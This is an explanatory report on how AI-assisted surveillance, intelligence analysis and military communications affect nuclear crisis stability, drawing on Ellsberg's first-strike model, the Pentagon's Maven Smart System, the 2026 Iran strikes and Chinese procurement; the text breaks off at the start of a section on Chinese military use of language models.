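# AI and Cyber Technology in Military Communications and ISR, and Their Effect on Nuclear Crisis Stability

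## What are military communications, ISR and nuclear crisis stability?

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military work of collecting information about an adversary and turning it into something commanders can use. Military communications are the cables, radios, satellites and relay aircraft that carry this information, along with advice and orders. Both now run largely on computer networks, and artificial intelligence (AI) software sorts and reads a growing share of the information.

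Leaders of nuclear-armed states rely on ISR and communications to judge whether a nuclear attack is coming and to reach their own nuclear forces after an attack. Crisis stability, the condition in which no side in a crisis sees an advantage in using nuclear weapons first, depends partly on how well leaders can do both. So a better sensor or a weaker radio link can affect a leader's choice between waiting and striking, even if no state builds new warheads.

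### How a sighting becomes intelligence

Surveillance is the systematic watching of a wide area or a single spot. Reconnaissance is a mission to get a specific piece of information at a specific time. "Intelligence" is the most ambiguous of the three terms, since people use it for the activity, the organisations that do it and the finished product. In *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023), the U.S. Air Force distinguishes ISR, which yields information and data, from intelligence, which analysts produce from them.

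The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) divides ISR work into five steps: task, collect, process, exploit and disseminate. Its running example is an enemy tank, which helps show how one piece of information moves through all five steps.

The first step is tasking. Staff turn a commander's question, such as whether an armoured unit is about to advance, into jobs for particular sensors and analysts.

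The next step is collection. An ordinary camera can see the tank, an infrared sensor can detect its heat, and an interceptor can pick up signals from any radios it may carry. Moving-target radar can track the tank while it moves, and synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from many successive echoes, can image it when it parks. The crew will try to defeat these sensors with camouflage, decoys and radio silence, so planners use several kinds together. An intercepted radio signal suggests where to look, long-range imaging shows whether anyone is there, moving-target radar follows whatever leaves, and an aircraft with a video camera confirms what it is.

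Processing turns the raw data into a form that a person or another machine can use, such as an image with a time and a location attached. In exploitation, analysts work out what the data means. They *detect* that something is present, *recognise* it as a vehicle, *classify* it as a tank and *identify* the exact model. Then they add context. The tank might be heading south towards friendly troops a kilometre away, which makes it a threat within weapons range. Or the enemy might have just finished an exercise, and the tank is returning to barracks. The sensor data could be identical in both cases, so the interpretation depends entirely on what the analyst knows and assumes about the adversary.

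Dissemination gets the result to the people who need it, in seconds for an attack warning or in months for a long study. The steps overlap and often run out of order, and a modern sensor may do several of them on board before anyone on the ground sees anything.

The chain works the same way for a truck carrying a nuclear missile as for the tank, but an error in judging whether the truck is going home has much more serious consequences.

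For the last two decades, the weak point in ISR has been the middle of the chain, between collecting data and using it. In 2009 Lieutenant General David Deptula, then head of U.S. Air Force ISR, predicted a future of "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that under traditional working methods, staff delete or never use most of what the sensors gather. Armed forces want AI in ISR mainly because of this backlog.

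### The kinds of AI involved

*Computer vision* is software that learns from labelled images to find and classify objects in new ones. People label the launchers, ships or aircraft in many thousands of pictures, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. It can then search new imagery far faster than any analyst, mostly on the lower rungs of the ladder. Each result is a guess with a confidence score, and the guesses tend to get worse as new images differ more from the training set, for example because of different weather, an unfamiliar vehicle or a good decoy.

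*Data fusion* combines reports from different sensors into one picture of what is where. The software has to determine, for instance, whether a radar track and a radio intercept come from the same vehicle. Agreement between two sensors is most useful when they would fail for different reasons, because if the same decoy can fool both, they can agree and still be wrong.

A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI model that has learned from huge amounts of text and can summarise, translate, answer questions and draft reports. In ISR, it is used towards the end of the chain, where the material is already in words. LLMs sometimes produce fluent statements that their source material does not support, which engineers call hallucination.

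All of these can feed a *decision-support system*, software that presents information, assessments or options to a human who decides. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) list the known weak points of such systems, including *automation bias*, a user's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Because of this bias, requiring a human to decide does not by itself guarantee that the human will question the system's output.

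### How leaders direct nuclear forces

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernising it will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The primer also reports that some estimate it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) puts the number at more than 200. Both counts are rough, because much of the equipment also serves conventional forces or missile defence and the total presumably depends on which systems are counted as NC3.

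The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. The example of a missile launched at the United States makes them easier to understand.

The first warning of a missile attack comes from satellites, which detect the heat of the rocket within minutes of launch. Ground radars detect the missile 10 to 20 minutes after launch, according to *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019). An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so waiting for radar confirmation uses up much of the time available. The United States still wants that confirmation because infrared satellites and radars work on different physical principles and are unlikely to make the same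 mistake. Operators compare the sensor data with other intelligence and confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, then uses judgement as well as the sensor data to assess how likely it is that North America is under attack.

**Conferencing.** The President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive the assessment in an emergency conference call. They may join from the White House, the Pentagon or an E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command centre.

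Only the President can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, prepares strike options in advance and can draw up new ones at short notice.

The order to use nuclear weapons goes out to missile crews, bombers and submarines as an authenticated *emergency action message*. The message travels by land line, radio and satellite, and E-6B aircraft can relay it to submarines at sea.

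**Force management** covers assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces so that they are ready when an order comes. Harvey adds the harder requirement of controlling whatever survives an attack. The communications links must also be able to carry an order to stop.

The whole nuclear command system must meet what Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call the "always/never" requirement. It must always carry out a genuine presidential order and never permit a launch without one. These two goals are in tension because a system designed to get an order through a half-destroyed network also has, other things being equal, fewer places to stop a false order.

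Harvey also complains that the Cold War system suited a "multiple choice test", which meant quickly picking one of a few major options in response to a massive incoming attack and took little bandwidth. He expects a future crisis to look more like an "essay test", with a conventional war already going on, perhaps one or two nuclear detonations, and a President who wants to consult allies and maybe the adversary too. Those consultations would need secure voice, video and data links that keep working after nuclear explosions. Some of these links, such as those through the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, carry both nuclear and ordinary military traffic, an example of the *entanglement* of nuclear and conventional forces.

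An opponent can also break into networks. *Cyber espionage* copies information from a network, while a *cyber attack* alters, disrupts or destroys the information or the network itself. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, points out that the same access can serve both purposes. For example, a tool that reads messages between senior leaders might also be able to change or delete them. A government that discovers an intruder during a crisis may have no quick way to tell whether it faces espionage or an attack.

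### Crisis stability and the fear of surprise

The idea of crisis stability comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. As Hersman and colleagues explain, a crisis is stable in his sense when fear of an imminent attack gives neither government a reason to launch its nuclear weapons first, and neither believes that it has such a reason. A crisis can therefore be unstable even when both governments prefer peace, if each suspects that the other is preparing to attack.

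Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side took account of the other's fear. One government worries that a second might strike. The second knows this and worries that the first will strike out of fear, and so on. Schelling asked whether this cycle could trap players who were entirely rational and understood their predicament.

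*Arms-race stability* exists when neither side has an incentive to enlarge or improve its nuclear forces for fear that the other will gain a meaningful advantage. It concerns years of budgets and construction, whereas crisis stability concerns a decision over hours or days. One can weaken without the other. A state that responds to better enemy surveillance by building several hundred more missiles worsens the arms race, but its forces may be harder to destroy in a crisis. Writers often group both under "strategic stability", and some include much more in the term. A chapter from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) argues that the main test of a definition should be conceptual clarity, partly because vague definitions are easy for critics to discredit. The narrow sense of crisis stability can also be written as a formula.

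### A simple model of the first strike

Daniel Ellsberg was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the U.S. military, when he wrote *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960). He reduced a government's choice to two options, Wait and Strike, and asked how strongly the government would have to expect an enemy attack before Strike looked better.

A stripped-down version needs only three quantities. Let *F* be the expected loss from striking first, *S* the loss if the opponent strikes first, and zero the loss if neither strikes. Let *p* be the probability, in the leader's mind, that an enemy attack is imminent. Striking costs *F*. Waiting costs *S* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is *p* × *S*. Striking first therefore looks better when *p* × *S* is greater than *F*, that is, when

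*p* > *F*/*S*.

The ratio *F*/*S* is the *first-strike threshold*, which Ellsberg called the "critical risk". The higher it is, the more certain a leader must be that an attack is coming before pre-empting it. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | F | S | Threshold (F/S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Better targeting lets a first strike destroy more enemy weapons | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
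| Fragile communications also make waiting more costly | 30 | 120 | 0.25 |

A leader who puts the chance of attack at 50 per cent initially faces an expected loss of 50 from waiting and 60 from striking, so the leader waits. Better targeting cuts the loss from striking to 30, and the leader, with the same beliefs about the enemy, now does better by attacking. The last row applies to a less worried leader, who puts the chance of attack at 28 per cent. With better targeting alone, this leader still waits, because waiting has an expected loss of 28 against 30 for striking. But if communications are so fragile that an enemy's first strike might leave the country unable to respond, *S* rises to 120, the expected loss from waiting rises to 33.6, and the leader does better by striking.

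The technology can thus affect crisis stability in three ways. An intelligence summary or a missile warning can change what leaders believe (*p*). Software that finds mobile launchers can change how well a first strike would work (*F*). Attacks on communications, or better protection of them, can change how much a state loses by waiting (*S*).

Each of these routes can also reduce the danger. A satellite image showing that the other side's launchers are still in their garrison lowers *p*. Sturdier communications that bring *S* down from 100 to 80 raise the threshold from 0.60 to 0.75. When a state makes its weapons harder to find, it raises its *opponent's F*, because a first strike against it would achieve less. Ellsberg favoured measures of this last kind, such as missile submarines and hardened or mobile land missiles. If *F* rises all the way to *S*, the threshold reaches 1, and the opponent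 gains nothing by striking first even if it is certain to be attacked.

A low threshold is worrying mainly because warning systems are never perfect. Ellsberg observed that if the critical risk is low enough, a strike could seem a rational response even to highly ambiguous signs of attack, "of the sort generated periodically by any warning system".

Each of the two governments also has its own *F*, *S* and *p*, and a single change can move several of them. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put exposed, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily have destroyed these missiles in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to what Moscow stood to lose by striking first. But they would have made an American first strike more effective, lowering the American *F* and raising the Soviet *S*, and both thresholds would have fallen. The same reasoning applies to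 surveillance. If country A gets much better at finding country B's launchers, A's first strike improves and B stands to lose more by waiting, so B may become the more dangerous of the two even though it has acquired nothing new.

### Escalation that nobody chose

The model describes *deliberate escalation*, in which a government weighs its options and chooses to widen or intensify a conflict, whether to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. *Inadvertent escalation* occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not expect to cross its opponent's threshold, as when a conventional air strike happens to damage part of the enemy's nuclear deterrent. *Accidental escalation* results from a mistake or an unauthorised act, as when a crew bombs the wrong target or strays over a border.

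The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study written for the U.S. Air Force, recommends deterrence to prevent deliberate escalation, and training, discipline and clear rules of engagement to prevent accidental escalation. Neither approach does much to prevent inadvertent escalation, in which one side misjudges what the other will tolerate. For that, the study recommends finding out where the opponent's thresholds lie and stating one's own. Some cases could reasonably fit more than one category. For example, a leader who orders a nuclear strike because of a false warning has acted deliberately, but on mistaken information.

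### What the model leaves out

Ellsberg called his framework "a machine for asking useful questions" and denied that it could provide answers. Its largest omission, at least in the simple version, is politics. That version sets the loss from "no nuclear war" at zero, which assumes that peace, or whatever is happening instead, is tolerable. His full formula drops that assumption. If a state already suffers a loss of *C* without nuclear war, the threshold becomes (*F* − *C*)/(*S* − *C*). If *F* is 60, *S* is 100 and a losing conventional war makes *C* 20, the threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.50 without any change in sensors or networks.

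Doctrine and geography matter too. China declares that it would never use nuclear weapons first, while Russia and the United States keep the option open. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missile flight times are short and leaders have less time to decide. Chernavskikh and Palayer include such differences among the factors that set a state's threshold, along with its alliances and the readiness of its forces. Governments also do not always want as much stability as they can get. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that Schelling advocated coercion as well as stability, and that the United States pursued both.

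Limiting leaders to two options is another simplification. Real leaders can disperse their forces, use a single weapon, call the other side, or wait ten minutes for radar to confirm a satellite warning. They can also panic or misunderstand a briefing, and Ellsberg allowed for impulsive behaviour and for subordinates who act without orders.

Nobody knows the values of *F* and *S*. Even if a military staff could narrow *F* to between 20 and 50 and *S* to between 90 and 130, which would be very precise for a war without precedent, the threshold could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.56. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a new technology makes a decision more or less likely, but a poor guide to how close anyone is to making it.

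## How does the United States use AI to turn surveillance data into intelligence?

The United States uses AI in intelligence mainly to filter imagery and other sensor data. Software marks what might matter, and people then examine what it has marked. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar's satellites alone would take about 31,000 analysts. If software set aside 99 per cent of the imagery, about 310 could do it, but nobody would look at the imagery set aside, so an object that the software missed might go unnoticed.

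Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But the images and summaries from AI intelligence analysis could still reach a President's advisers in a nuclear crisis and change how likely an enemy attack looks (*p* in Ellsberg's model) or how well a first strike might work (*F*).

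### From labelled images to an analyst's screen

People first draw boxes around objects in old images and label each one, for example as a tank, fuel truck or missile launcher. Developers train a detection program on most of these images and test it on the rest. Trucks are easy to detect because there are millions of pictures of them, but a launcher that its owner has shown only twice, on parade in sunny weather, is much harder.

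Labelling is also slow and takes skill. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery for the armed forces and the intelligence services. *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* (Albon, 2025) reports that the NGA needed to invest more in labelling and computing power.

The program gives each box it draws on a new image a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80 per cent of boxes with that score are right. Developers can use test images to measure how often boxes with a given score are right, but the rate may be different in another country or season.

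Someone then has to choose the alert threshold, the score above which a detection goes to an analyst. Suppose that images of a region show 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and that an analyst needs one minute per alert. With invented but plausible numbers, the choice looks like this:

| Alert threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False detections | Share of alerts that are right | Analyst time |
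|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 95 | 5 | 4,000 | 2% | 68 hours |
| 0.60 | 80 | 20 | 400 | 17% | 8 hours |
| 0.90 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 71% | 70 minutes |

At the middle setting, the software wrongly flags only 0.4 per cent of ordinary vehicles, but five out of six alerts are wrong because ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers by 999 to 1. If the region held 10 launchers instead of 100, the same software would produce about 8 correct alerts and 400 false ones.

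The best threshold depends on the task. A staff choosing targets might prefer the high threshold, while a staff watching for a surprise attack might accept the low one and hire more analysts. In a crisis, officers would probably feel pressure to lower the threshold for fear of missing a launcher. The system would then report more false launchers just when leaders are most ready to believe in them. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better detector improves every row of the table.

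With video, the software predicts where each box should be in the next frame and links the boxes that fit best to form a track. A vehicle that the software detects in fifty successive frames is more credible than one it detects once, though a good decoy will fool it in every frame. Satellites rarely allow such tracking. Three hours after a pass, a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 150 kilometres of its last known position, so the next image gives a new detection with no certain link to the old one.

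The next step is fusion, which combines detections with data from other sensors. For example, most large ships broadcast their identity and position by transponder. If a radar satellite detects a ship and the nearest transponder report is ten minutes old, the software searches for a match within about 6 kilometres, the distance a ship travels in that time at 20 knots. If it finds a match, it attaches the ship's name to the detection. If it finds none, the transponder may be broken, or the crew may have switched it off, which is worth an analyst's attention. A match can also be wrong, because a busy strait may have several ships within 6 kilometres and a crew can broadcast a false identity. The software matches intercepted radio signals in the same way, but usually searches a larger area because an intercept may locate its source only roughly.

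The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how one Army headquarters puts AI detections on a map. After a satellite pass, algorithms process the optical or radar image, and the detections appear as a live map layer for the whole staff. The object classes include towed artillery, radars, surface vessels and transporter erector launchers, vehicles that carry nuclear missiles in some countries. In live video, according to CSIS, a detected object appears inside a yellow box, and a person confirms or rejects the label.

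### What language models add

An analyst with 2,000 intercepted messages in a foreign language can ask a large language model, in English, which ones mention a certain brigade, then have it translate those messages and draft a report.

The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the main American platform for this work. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, which list a tool for asking questions about uploaded documents, another for building assistants that can access an organisation's own data, and a policy library that helps staff decide what they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent.

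That last use matters most in a nuclear crisis, because a leader's estimate of *p* depends on whether launchers have left their garrison for an exercise or for war.

Detectors and language models make different kinds of errors. A detector's error occurs at a particular spot in an image, where an analyst can check it. Developers can count its misses and false detections on a test set, and users can adjust the detection threshold. A language model summarizing reports may hallucinate, confuse two units with similar names, or change "possibly moving" to "moving". It may also leave out the one message that contradicts the rest. Links to the source documents help an analyst catch an invented statement, but they do little to reveal an omission, which the analyst can find only by reading the material the summary was supposed to replace. A summary paragraph also has no single score that works like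 a detection score.

The two kinds of error can add up. If a language model summarises the 480 alerts in the middle row of the table, 400 of them false, it could fluently report heavy launcher activity across the region.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to work through its backlog of drone video. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, traces it to a memo by Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, who put a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, in charge. The first product, an algorithm for video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, reached the Middle East in December 2017. After a week it was about 80 per cent accurate for people, vehicles and types of building, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested,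 and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

People often use "Maven" to mean either the programme or its software platform. CSIS reserves the name for the whole programme, including the detection algorithms. The platform, called the Maven Smart System, displays the algorithms' output alongside other information. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with the contractors through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

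In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data include drone video, radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals, documents, and the positions and condition of friendly forces. Much of the benefit comes from having all this in one place. Cukor recalled that before such tools his people spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

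From 2022, NGA handled the Maven Smart System's imagery functions, including the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed the text functions. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered oversight of the whole platform to move to that office. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America. The government owns the platform and a contractor operates it (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The contract ceiling is nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

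Use of Maven has grown quickly. It had just over 20,000 active users in May 2025, MeriTalk reported. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The same month, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

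Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, describes the platform's spread into logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting, so an unknown share of its 100,000 users may not use it for intelligence.

### Measured speed and accuracy

The best-known result comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, where Probasco found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, and the software's developers work alongside the soldiers. The comparison does not include an error rate. It is good evidence that software can save a great deal of labour, but rather weak evidence about how a staff would cope with an enemy who is hiding and jamming.

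Other official figures also measure speed or volume. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that one unit's targeting cell had gone from sensing a target to engaging it in minutes instead of hours during an exercise, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. In Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*, he credits computer vision with letting analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year. An anonymous NGA official in Manson's book makes the much larger claim that computer vision speeds up targeting tenfold and language models another fivefold, but CSIS's account of it includes no test conditions.

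Army leaders hope that a unit will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds per decision for each person if the 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon cell divide the work evenly.

Accuracy figures are scarcer and older. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later cited, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The models have probably improved since. The 60 per cent figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that the software found 60 per cent of the real objects, or that 60 per cent of its labels were right, in which case it might have missed any number of objects. A single percentage cannot describe both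 missed objects and wrong labels, as the table of thresholds shows.

NGA has begun to set standards for such models. According to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026), the agency ran a campaign until July 2026 to accredit computer-vision models, and its deputy director, Brett Markham, said it "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced AI models itself.

### The 2026 war with Iran

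The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials have said, mostly in general terms, that AI helped. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that AI tools sifted data in seconds and could shorten some processes from hours or days to seconds, while humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not identify any system. In April Cooper told reporters that he had met teams using AI "every single day", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

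Stanley was more specific at a Palantir conference on 12 March. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said that Maven had combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. In September he said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Cooper (2026), in *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services*, gives a similar total of more than 13,500 strikes, but he mainly praises cheap attack drones as the innovation and does not mention AI in intelligence analysis. There is good official evidence that analysts used Maven, but much less evidence of how many targets it contributed to.

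Two anonymous sources told the Washington Post that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a passage reproduced by the blogger skybrian. The New York Times (2026) states that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The two accounts may describe the same thing, since a tool that ranks points of interest for a planner can look like one that suggests targets, especially if the planner accepts most of them.

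Claude's place in Maven was already in doubt when the war began. Anthropic had refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use", the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS could not establish which company's model, if any, would replace it.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed scores of children. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told the Washington Post that a preliminary investigation pointed to an American strike and that outdated intelligence was the likely cause (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The New York Times reported that investigators also looked at whether AI was to blame.

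Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites anonymous sources who blame people for the strike. Satellite images showed that walls and a separate entrance had been added to the school, but reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new photographs. Three sources later told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials had bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

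If these accounts are right, the school was mistaken for a barracks because the database was out of date, not because of a detector error, and people went ahead despite a warning about the database. Faster software would not have fixed either problem, and it may have left less time to check each target by increasing the number of targets per day.

### Automated change detection

Software can make the comparison that the Minab reviewers apparently lacked. A change-detection program aligns two images of the same place from different dates, compares them and is designed to ignore irrelevant differences, such as those caused by shadows, snow and harvested fields. The remaining differences might include a new road, a new building or a wall around a school.

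In February 2026 Vantor, the successor to Maxar's imagery business, announced a contract to supply NGA with AI change detection. According to Oxford (2026), *NGA taps Vantor for AI change detection from space*, the contract is worth $5.3 million and the service combines data from optical and radar satellites to report changes in terrain and land use.

Staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) handle hundreds of requests a year for updated maps and navigation data, and they keep records on more than 600 evacuation sites in 189 countries. They still look for changes largely by hand, according to Washington Technology's *NGA wants ideas for automatically spotting changes in its geospatial data* (2026), because existing tools require a user who already knows where to look. In June the agency asked companies to propose a system that would find relevant changes anywhere in the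 world without that help. The system should also analyse past changes on demand, according to Vance's *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* (2026). NGA warned bidders in its *Foundation GEOINT (FG) Change Detection (CD) Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* that "Funds are not presently available for this effort."

Thresholds are again the difficulty. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so a program that raised one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometres would produce about 149,000 each time it covered all that land. The project is also about mapping, so its value in a nuclear crisis would be indirect. It might reveal a new tunnel entrance at a missile base over several months, but it is not designed to notice a launcher leaving one afternoon.

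### What AI has not removed

Software can find objects only in the images that sensors have taken. Markham complained in May 2026 about people who want to know "everything about everything all the time", and ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that officials consider continuous, real-time insight out of reach. More satellites will narrow the gaps in coverage, but they will also increase the amount of data waiting to be analyzed. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, the NGA director's statement to Congress, expects the agency's intake of data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

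Clouds block optical cameras. Radar satellites can capture images through cloud and in darkness, but these look different from photographs, so a detector must be trained on them separately. Neither type of sensor can image what is under a solid roof or inside a tunnel. Camouflage also still works. In Ukraine, where both sides have had years to practise hiding from drones, one practitioner told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged".

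Algorithms can also perform worse in unfamiliar conditions. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm got worse when the weather shifted, and they worked with the developers to improve it. They had time to do this because the programme ran on a 90-day cycle of development and testing. A crisis may last only a week, too short for such a cycle, and a sensible adversary would save its best decoys for a crisis. Retraining is even harder when the new images are classified because, as Mazol explained, the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres and is short of secure computing power.

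Informed observers disagree on whether faster targeting weakens human validation. CSIS holds that the Maven Smart System can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Defense One (2026) warns that the push for speed could overwhelm planners' ability to validate the data. CSIS's claim is more likely to hold for an analyst with ten minutes per detection than for one with 72 seconds.

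The threshold also affects the analysts. If five out of six alerts are false, analysts get used to dismissing them and may dismiss a real launcher. If nearly all are correct, analysts may stop checking them closely, which is called automation bias. Airports address a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage X-rays and counting how many the screeners catch. An intelligence agency could test its analysts the same way, using both real and false detections.

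## How far have other nuclear-armed states and private companies gone?

China's armed forces are buying AI for many kinds of intelligence work. The evidence for the other nuclear-armed states is thinner, and there is no solid public evidence that any of them relies on AI to judge whether a nuclear attack is under way.

A claim's reliability depends on its source. An official statement shows what a government is willing to admit or wants others to believe. A procurement record shows that a military unit ordered something, but not that the product arrived or works. Papers and patents show what engineers have designed or tested. The remaining claims are inferences by outside analysts. For example, an analyst concludes that a new bomber may carry AI because it must combine data from several sensors and AI is good at this.

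### China's purchases and satellites

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), written for SIPRI, is the broadest survey. Its firmest evidence on Chinese intelligence is a set of procurement records, mostly from 2020. Many involve the Strategic Support Force, which ran China's military satellites and cyber operations until a reorganisation in 2024.

| Buyer | Supplier | Order |
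|---|---|---|
| Strategic Support Force | Beijing Uxsino | Software to analyse geospatial information |
| Strategic Support Force units and state satellite institutes | Various | Image analysis and data fusion systems to build into satellites |
| Strategic Support Force | EverSec | An AI platform to detect cyber threats and give early warning of them |
| A Strategic Support Force unit | Nanjing Glaucus-Tech | A system for processing text in several languages |

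The Pentagon uses Maven for much the same jobs. None of the orders mentions nuclear forces, and the "early warning" in the EverSec contract refers to intruders in computer networks, not missiles.

Some Chinese satellites apparently search their own images for objects while in orbit. They can then send down each object's type and position instead of the whole image, so users get the result sooner. The Taijing-4 03, a radar satellite that imaged the US naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, is believed to carry AI processors for this purpose. Saalman cites a press report that another satellite, the Jilin-1, identifies small objects with 95 per cent precision, which does not measure how many objects it misses.

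China has plenty of images to search. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) counts more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of ISR, including 67 launched in 2024.

Missile-warning sensors are much better documented than any AI behind them. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government lists strategic early warning and command and control among the nuclear capabilities it is building. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the alert. The department believes China wants this system for an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch its own missiles before the incoming ones land.

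The evidence that AI helps with any of this is weak. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly worked on software to predict the path of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre in flight. Beyond that, Saalman mostly describes what AI would improve if China added it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, an earlier study for the State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) found very little in authoritative Chinese sources about AI in China's own nuclear operations, but still thought China would likely consider a wide range of uses.

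### Language models in Chinese military intelligence

The Chinese military's interest in generative AI, which includes LLMs, is easier to document. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the private threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, draws on Chinese patents, journals, procurement records and contractors' publicity.

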